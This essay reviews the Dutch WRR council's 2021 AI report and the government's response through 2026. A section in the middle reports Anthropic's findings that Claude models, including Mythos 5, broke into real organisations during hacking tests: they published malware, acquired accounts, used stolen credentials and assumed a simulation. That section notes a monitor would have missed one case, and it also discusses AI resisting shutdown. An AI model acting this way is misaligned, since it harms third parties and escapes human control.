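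### Was malicious AI only a myth?

The chapter on demystification discusses eight "myths" about AI and digital technology. One is that AI is neutral, which Prins and colleagues refute with cases such as COMPAS, an American program that overestimated the risk that Black people would reoffend. Two others are that AI will soon match humans and that malicious AI may turn against them.

The council did not rule out human-level AI, but judged it far out of reach with the methods of 2021. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Prins and colleagues sided with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who answered that nobody is colonising Mars yet, whereas companies are investing heavily in general AI. They also thought public contests gave a false impression of progress. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, for example,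 but almost 95% of the answers in that game are titles of Wikipedia pages. A cancer centre in Texas stopped working with Watson in 2017 because some of its advice was "unsafe and incorrect". The council expected "narrow" AI like Watson to surpass people at more individual skills long before any AI matched them in general.

Prins and colleagues made three main objections to the fear of malicious AI. The fear projects human traits such as jealousy and lust for power onto machines, although intelligence doesn't entail such desires. It assumes human-level AI, which was not in sight. It also draws attention away from dangers that already exist.

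The council concluded that single-minded AI without goals of its own is a greater danger than AI with evil plans. Such a machine could pursue a goal that people have chosen badly. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a very intelligent machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It might wipe out humanity so that nobody could interfere.

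There is a good case for putting present harms first. The benefits scandal had already happened, and employers were screening applicants with emotion-recognition software that had no scientific basis. Officials have limited time, and they can investigate a faulty benefits system today, while there is little to inspect in a hypothetical superintelligence. The council made the same point about self-driving cars. People debated whom a car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash while simpler driver-assistance systems were already causing casualties.

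The council listed the idea of AI turning against humanity among the myths, but it also described one route to an AI catastrophe as a real risk. The paperclip machine counts against the myth label because it destroys humanity without malice, so the argument that machines lack human desires doesn't rule it out. Russell explains the mechanism with a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stop people from switching it off because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Money, access and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable machine might seek them without wanting power for its own sake.

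The AI company Anthropic has since documented small-scale cases of this kind of behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In September Anthropic published an alignment assessment, a study of whether the models had behaved as their makers intended, and added a fourth incident.

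In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. It decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and needed an email address to register. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and found a free disposable email service instead. Fifteen systems installed the software. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that all this was a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

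In July the company considered the incidents closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide anything. That supports the council's view of malice, and the incidents are no evidence that any AI wants to take over the world. The models were doing hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they act in ordinary use.

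The incidents show that a model can harm real organisations while pursuing a task that people gave it, that it can look for money and accounts along the way, and that human control can fail. Anthropic admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, so developers can reduce the problem but haven't solved it. These are Anthropic's findings about its own products, though it has given the evaluator METR wide access for an independent investigation. A faulty connection wasn't always to blame. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by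 the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

The incidents also count against the council's confidence that human-level AI was far off. In each run, a single general model, not a program built for one skill, worked actively for roughly 10 to 34 hours. This doesn't show that such models match people at everything, but "narrow" no longer describes them well.

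The council's chapter is better reasoned than its summary. The chapter separates malice from badly chosen goals, while the summary simply lists AI turning against humanity among the extreme images of AI. WRR's *Five tasks for embedding AI in society* (2023), the text of a short animation, also refers to "puncturing unrealistic doomsday scenarios". None of the ten recommendations mentions systems that pursue a goal beyond the limits people set, although the council called this the more realistic risk.

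### Self-driving cars and human authors

Prins and colleagues were sceptical about self-driving cars. Since at least 2012, people had been promising that these cars were only a few years away, but the report's final chapter describes them as still far from able to move independently in a complex environment. A program might not even recognise a traffic cone that had fallen over.

The council was already too pessimistic about driverless taxis in some places. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, a year before the council published its advice. By 2025 it was also selling rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. Its cars use ordinary streets, without the special lanes or altered signs that the council thought might help. But they only drive in areas that the company has mapped and tested, so the council's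 doubts were more justified about a car that can drive anywhere.

Prins and colleagues also expect that people will continue to draft advice like theirs. They say this on the first page of the introduction and state that people wrote their entire report. The introduction opens with lines from a newspaper article supposedly written by a robot. *The Guardian* had published the article in 2020 as an essay by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, but human editors had assembled it from eight attempts.

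This is out of date as a forecast about drafting, because language models can now turn many sources into a long, orderly policy text without an editor to join the pieces. But the council also questioned experts, decided which of their views to follow and took responsibility for the advice, and someone still has to take that responsibility.

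## What did the Dutch government do with the advice?

The cabinet adopted the council's term "system technology" and accepted one recommendation outright, the algorithm register. It answered most of the others by listing work that ministries were already doing. It declined to set up a coordination centre, and the House of Representatives later voted against one.

The government took eleven months to reply to the report. Blok had thought the next cabinet might answer before the summer of 2022, but it replied in October, a few weeks before ChatGPT was released.

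### The reply of October 2022

Six cabinet members signed the letter, including Micky Adriaansens, the minister of economic affairs, and Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation. In the text published by the Tweede Kamer, they agreed with the WRR that AI is a system technology rather than an "ordinary" one, and that it has a fundamental effect on the economy and society. They added that the effect is not only negative, citing drones that inspect wind turbines and software that helps doctors diagnose cancer.

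The Dutch cabinet answered the separate recommendations in an eighteen-page annex, *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*. It agreed most clearly to the algorithm register, which it promised to set up and eventually make compulsory by law for government organisations. The register would cover at least the high-risk algorithms and describe the purpose of each one, its expected consequences and whether its use was proportionate. The cabinet gave no date for the law. The WRR had also wanted compulsory periodic evaluations, but the cabinet relied on an existing guideline under which government bodies should set up a feedback cycle once an algorithm is running.

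The cabinet endorsed several other recommendations without adding much to existing policy. It agreed that officials should learn about AI, and referred to a digital strategy for central government from September 2021, two months before the WRR published its report. To improve public understanding of AI, it listed a national AI course, a travelling programme of debates and exhibitions, and plans to teach digital literacy in schools.

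As ways to strengthen civil society organisations, the cabinet pointed to online training for care workers and teachers, and to a working group at the Social and Economic Council (SER), where unions and employers advise the government. Both may be useful, but neither gives a patients' organisation the money or staff to examine a hospital's algorithm.

On feedback, the cabinet relied mainly on the draft EU AI Act, which would require suppliers of high-risk systems to explain them to the organisations that use them, and those organisations to report risks back. Neither duty involves citizens, who were often the first to notice mistakes in the cases that worried the council. The cabinet did have one good example of citizens taking part. The Sociale Verzekeringsbank, which pays state pensions, consults panels of about 250 people while it develops, uses and evaluates algorithms.

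For "AI diplomacy", the cabinet listed trade missions, work on technical standards, negotiations over a Council of Europe treaty on AI and a conference on military AI planned for 2023. It fully agreed with the WRR that curbing commercial surveillance requires a change in the balance of power in digital markets, but thought the EU could do this most effectively. That is reasonable for a small country in a single market. It also means most of the legislation in this part of the reply was already under way in the EU.

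### What the cabinet declined

The council had asked where the Netherlands should specialise, but the cabinet declined to choose particular fields for a Dutch "AI identity". It preferred to develop knowledge that many sectors could use, for instance about sharing data. It then used the phrase in a different sense, describing human-centred AI as a core value of the Dutch AI identity. Almost any European government would endorse that value, so it doesn't answer the council's question.

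The cabinet also did not want to make broad choices in advance about how to regulate AI. It argued that the right instrument depends on the context, and that the constitution, human rights treaties and privacy law already provided a firm foundation. The council would have agreed about context, but its proposed legislative agenda was about what kind of digital society the Netherlands wanted, and the cabinet mostly answered a narrower question about legal instruments.

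The council had also asked that the annual cybersecurity assessment cover information threats. The cabinet replied that this assessment concentrates on cyber incidents, and that a separate one on threats from other states covers disinformation where relevant. Both are published without political direction, so the cabinet was reluctant to promise anything about their content. I think this is the most convincing of the refusals, because people would trust a threat assessment less if ministers chose its subjects.

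Instead of the coordination centre, the cabinet offered the *Ambtelijke Commissie Digitalisering*. This committee of senior officials from nearly every ministry had started work that summer. To support it, the ministries would hold regular talks about AI, collect information from regulators and executive agencies, and keep track of relevant research. This covered much of what the council wanted the centre to do. The cabinet did not create a new committee of ministers for digital questions, and the officials would advise the existing ministerial committees.

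### The debate in January 2023

Four members of parliament discussed the reply with Adriaansens and Van Huffelen on 25 January 2023. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), the harshest critic was Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV, a right-wing populist party then in opposition. She called the reply "window dressing" and complained that the cabinet presented plans, working groups and strategies as if they were results.

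One of Van Weerdenburg's examples was the 2 million euros a year for digital skills that the cabinet had mentioned in its answer on demystifying AI. She pointed out that this money was meant for people who struggle to use a computer at all. Van Huffelen replied that four or five million people in the Netherlands could not fully take part in digital life, and that basic skills were an important but insufficient part of understanding AI. That is a good reason to spend the money, but Van Weerdenburg was right that it is not a new investment in knowledge of AI.

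The other members were milder. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66, a governing party, pointed out that the cabinet had just launched the register and an algorithm supervisor, and Van Weerdenburg conceded that this counted as action. Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD, the prime minister's party, complimented the cabinet and thought coordination was already happening in another form. Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks worried about exceptions to the register for law enforcement, where mistakes can restrict people's rights. Van Huffelen answered that the public could still see that such an algorithm existed, and that the supervisor would have access to the details.

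Most of the disagreement was about the coordination centre. Adriaansens argued that the council's goal was coordination and that a centre was only one means to it. The officials' committee would connect the ministries, a new directorate at the data protection authority would connect the regulators, and the Dutch AI Coalition, a partnership of about 500 organisations, including companies, universities and public bodies, would connect everyone else. She thought a body outside the ministries would shift responsibility away from them. Van Weerdenburg objected that parliament could not see what a committee of officials was doing and would have to rely on what ministers reported about it.

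Van Weerdenburg's objection was fair, but she wanted an independent body that anyone in society could approach, whereas the council had proposed a centre for people inside government. The minister's point about responsibility is a stronger argument against her version than against the council's.

### The vote on the coordination centre

Two months later, in *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga*, Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga (2023) asked the government to adopt the council's recommendation and report on progress soon. In the debate on 28 March, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie*, Van Weerdenburg took a position closer to the minister's than before. She explained that existing organisations could form the centre, as long as someone was able to push the minister to act. Adriaansens still advised against the motion but agreed to monitor whether the current structure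 worked.

The House rejected the motion on 4 April 2023. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023) lists supporters ranging from the Socialist Party and GroenLinks on the left to the PVV and the orthodox Protestant SGP on the right. All four governing parties (the VVD, D66, the CDA and the ChristenUnie) voted against, as did the far-right Forum for Democracy.

D66's vote against the WRR's main organisational proposal is surprising because the party's own Dekker-Abdulaziz had drawn heavily on the council's report in January. She had cited it in calling AI a system technology, and had closed her speech with its five changes of approach, from "image to understanding" to "nation to network". She had also asked the minister for a centre of expertise.

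On the same day, the House adopted a motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski calling for a single vision on new AI products such as generative AI, which produces text or images. The motion gave the accelerating development of these products as its reason and did not mention the WRR. The government published such a vision in January 2024.

### The register and the "AI licence" after 2023

The register opened before anyone was legally required to publish algorithms in it. In January 2023 Van Huffelen expected that requirement in 2024 at the earliest. The cabinet first had to decide which algorithms to include and what organisations should disclose about them, and it wanted these rules to fit the EU AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Without a requirement, each organisation could choose whether to publish, which is a weakness if the register is meant to expose algorithms that organisations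 would rather not discuss.

The cabinet also left much of the council's idea of an "AI licence" to European law. In 2022 it agreed that people who work with AI need training, but it did not set up its own licence. It expected the AI Act to require a person with suitable competence, training and authority to oversee each high-risk system, and later standards to clarify what "suitable" meant. Adriaansens added in the debate that the Dutch AI Coalition was working on a certificate for professionals who use AI or make decisions about it.

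The final AI Act went further in one respect. From February 2025, Article 4 obliged organisations that supply or use AI to do what they could to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy". This duty covered far more than high-risk systems, but it was much looser than a licence because it required no exam or certificate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty with encouragement from the Commission and the member states. The Dutch senate noted in April 2026 that final negotiations on the package containing this proposal were about to start and could still change it (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

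### Who coordinates and supervises AI?

The cabinet went further on supervision than the council had advised. It funded an algorithm supervisor within the data protection authority, the *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, with 1 million euros for 2023, rising to 3.6 million. The authority's new directorate coordinates other regulators rather than replacing them, which still fits the council's preference for inspectors who know their own field. The plans for enforcing the AI Act also rely on existing authorities, including the data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure.

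Parliament returned to the subject in September 2025, when the *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra* argued that the government had a blind spot for AI and called for a council of independent experts. Unlike the WRR's coordination centre, this council would advise the government from outside. The motion passed, and the voting record of the Tweede Kamer shows that D66 and the ChristenUnie voted for it, though both had opposed the coordination centre.

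The cabinet had advised against the motion and did not set up a new council. State Secretary Eddie van Marum explained why on 9 December, in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). He wanted to avoid overlapping structures and listed bodies that already advised on AI, starting with the WRR, which had itself once asked for a new AI body. He would instead turn to the NDS-Raad, a recently formed board of outside experts and officials that advises on the whole national digital strategy.

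Many researchers thought this was not enough. VU Amsterdam's *Broad coalition of experts calls on establishing an independent AI Council* (2026) reports that in January 2026 more than fifty professors and other experts petitioned Rianne Letschert, who was leading the coalition talks. They wanted an AI council with a legal mandate and no seats for individual companies. They noted that Britain, Canada, Germany, France and Belgium already had central advisory structures, while the Netherlands had none.

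The next cabinet gave the subject to Willemijn Aerdts, state secretary for digital economy and sovereignty (Beelen, 2026, *De agenda van staatssecretaris Willemijn Aerdts*). On 6 November 2026 Aerdts sent parliament a 28-page vision on AI. It is meant to bring AI into Dutch society while limiting reliance on foreign powers (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*). IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026) puts the investment at 120 million euros, for infrastructure, safety and help for smaller businesses.

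This is a considerable change from 2022, when the cabinet named the United States first among the "like-minded" countries with which it hoped to reduce unwanted dependence. The council had also warned about dependence on large technology companies, but by 2026 the cabinet had other reasons to worry about it. In its answers to parliament about the coordination centre and the committee of ministers, in 2022, 2023 and 2025, the cabinet relied on other arrangements instead.

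### The spread of the term

The term "system technology" has spread more widely than most of the recommendations. The cabinet endorsed it in 2022, members of parliament from governing and opposition parties used it in 2023, and the SER took it up in 2025. Several of them credited the WRR for the term.

The underlying idea is harder to trace. The Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens by saying that AI could profoundly change society, the economy, the labour market, government and national security. The professors who petitioned Letschert described AI as a "system-level transformation". The cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie op het SER-advies over werk en AI* (2026) says that AI will change society in any case, so the question is how to steer the change responsibly. These views resemble the council's thinking about embedding, but by 2026 anyone who followed the news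 could have reached them without reading the report, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

### Did the report cause any of this?

The register, which looks like the council's greatest success, had other causes. In a footnote to its promise of a legal duty, the cabinet cited two parliamentary papers. The older one dates from the 2020–2021 session, before the WRR published its report, and belongs to the parliamentary file on the childcare benefits scandal. After a debate about the scandal, the House also adopted a motion against the use of ethnic origin in risk models, and in 2023 ministries were still checking their algorithms to carry it out. The council probably strengthened the case for a register, but the cabinet might well have set one up without the council's advice.

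In December 2025 the Dutch cabinet was preparing an international AI strategy, which resembles the WRR's ninth recommendation. But the strategy may not have come from the WRR's advice. The cabinet had promised it in response to a motion of May 2024, and mentioned it in a reply to a different adviser, the Advisory Council on International Affairs.

When asked in the 2023 debate why the cabinet had requested advice and then seemed not to need it, Adriaansens answered that the policy and the report had developed side by side and had perhaps not been connected well enough. The WRR had taken more than three years to produce the report, and the ministries had continued making policy in the meantime.

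More and more others also advise the government on AI. On the day Aerdts presented the new vision, the cabinet answered the SER and published the *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026), which responds to a proposed national AI strategy and to a scenario in which Europe falls behind. Six weeks earlier it had published the *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026), which answers a paper by Laurens Dassen, a member of parliament for the pro-European party Volt. With so many advisers, it is rarely possible to credit a policy to the WRR's 2021 report alone.

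The best evidence of influence is a much smaller measure, for which the cabinet itself gave the WRR's advice as the reason. In 2022 it wrote that the officials' committee alone was not enough to provide the stronger coordination that the WRR had advised. It therefore announced the regular talks on AI between ministries and the collection of information from regulators and agencies. This was a weaker substitute for the centre that the WRR had asked for.
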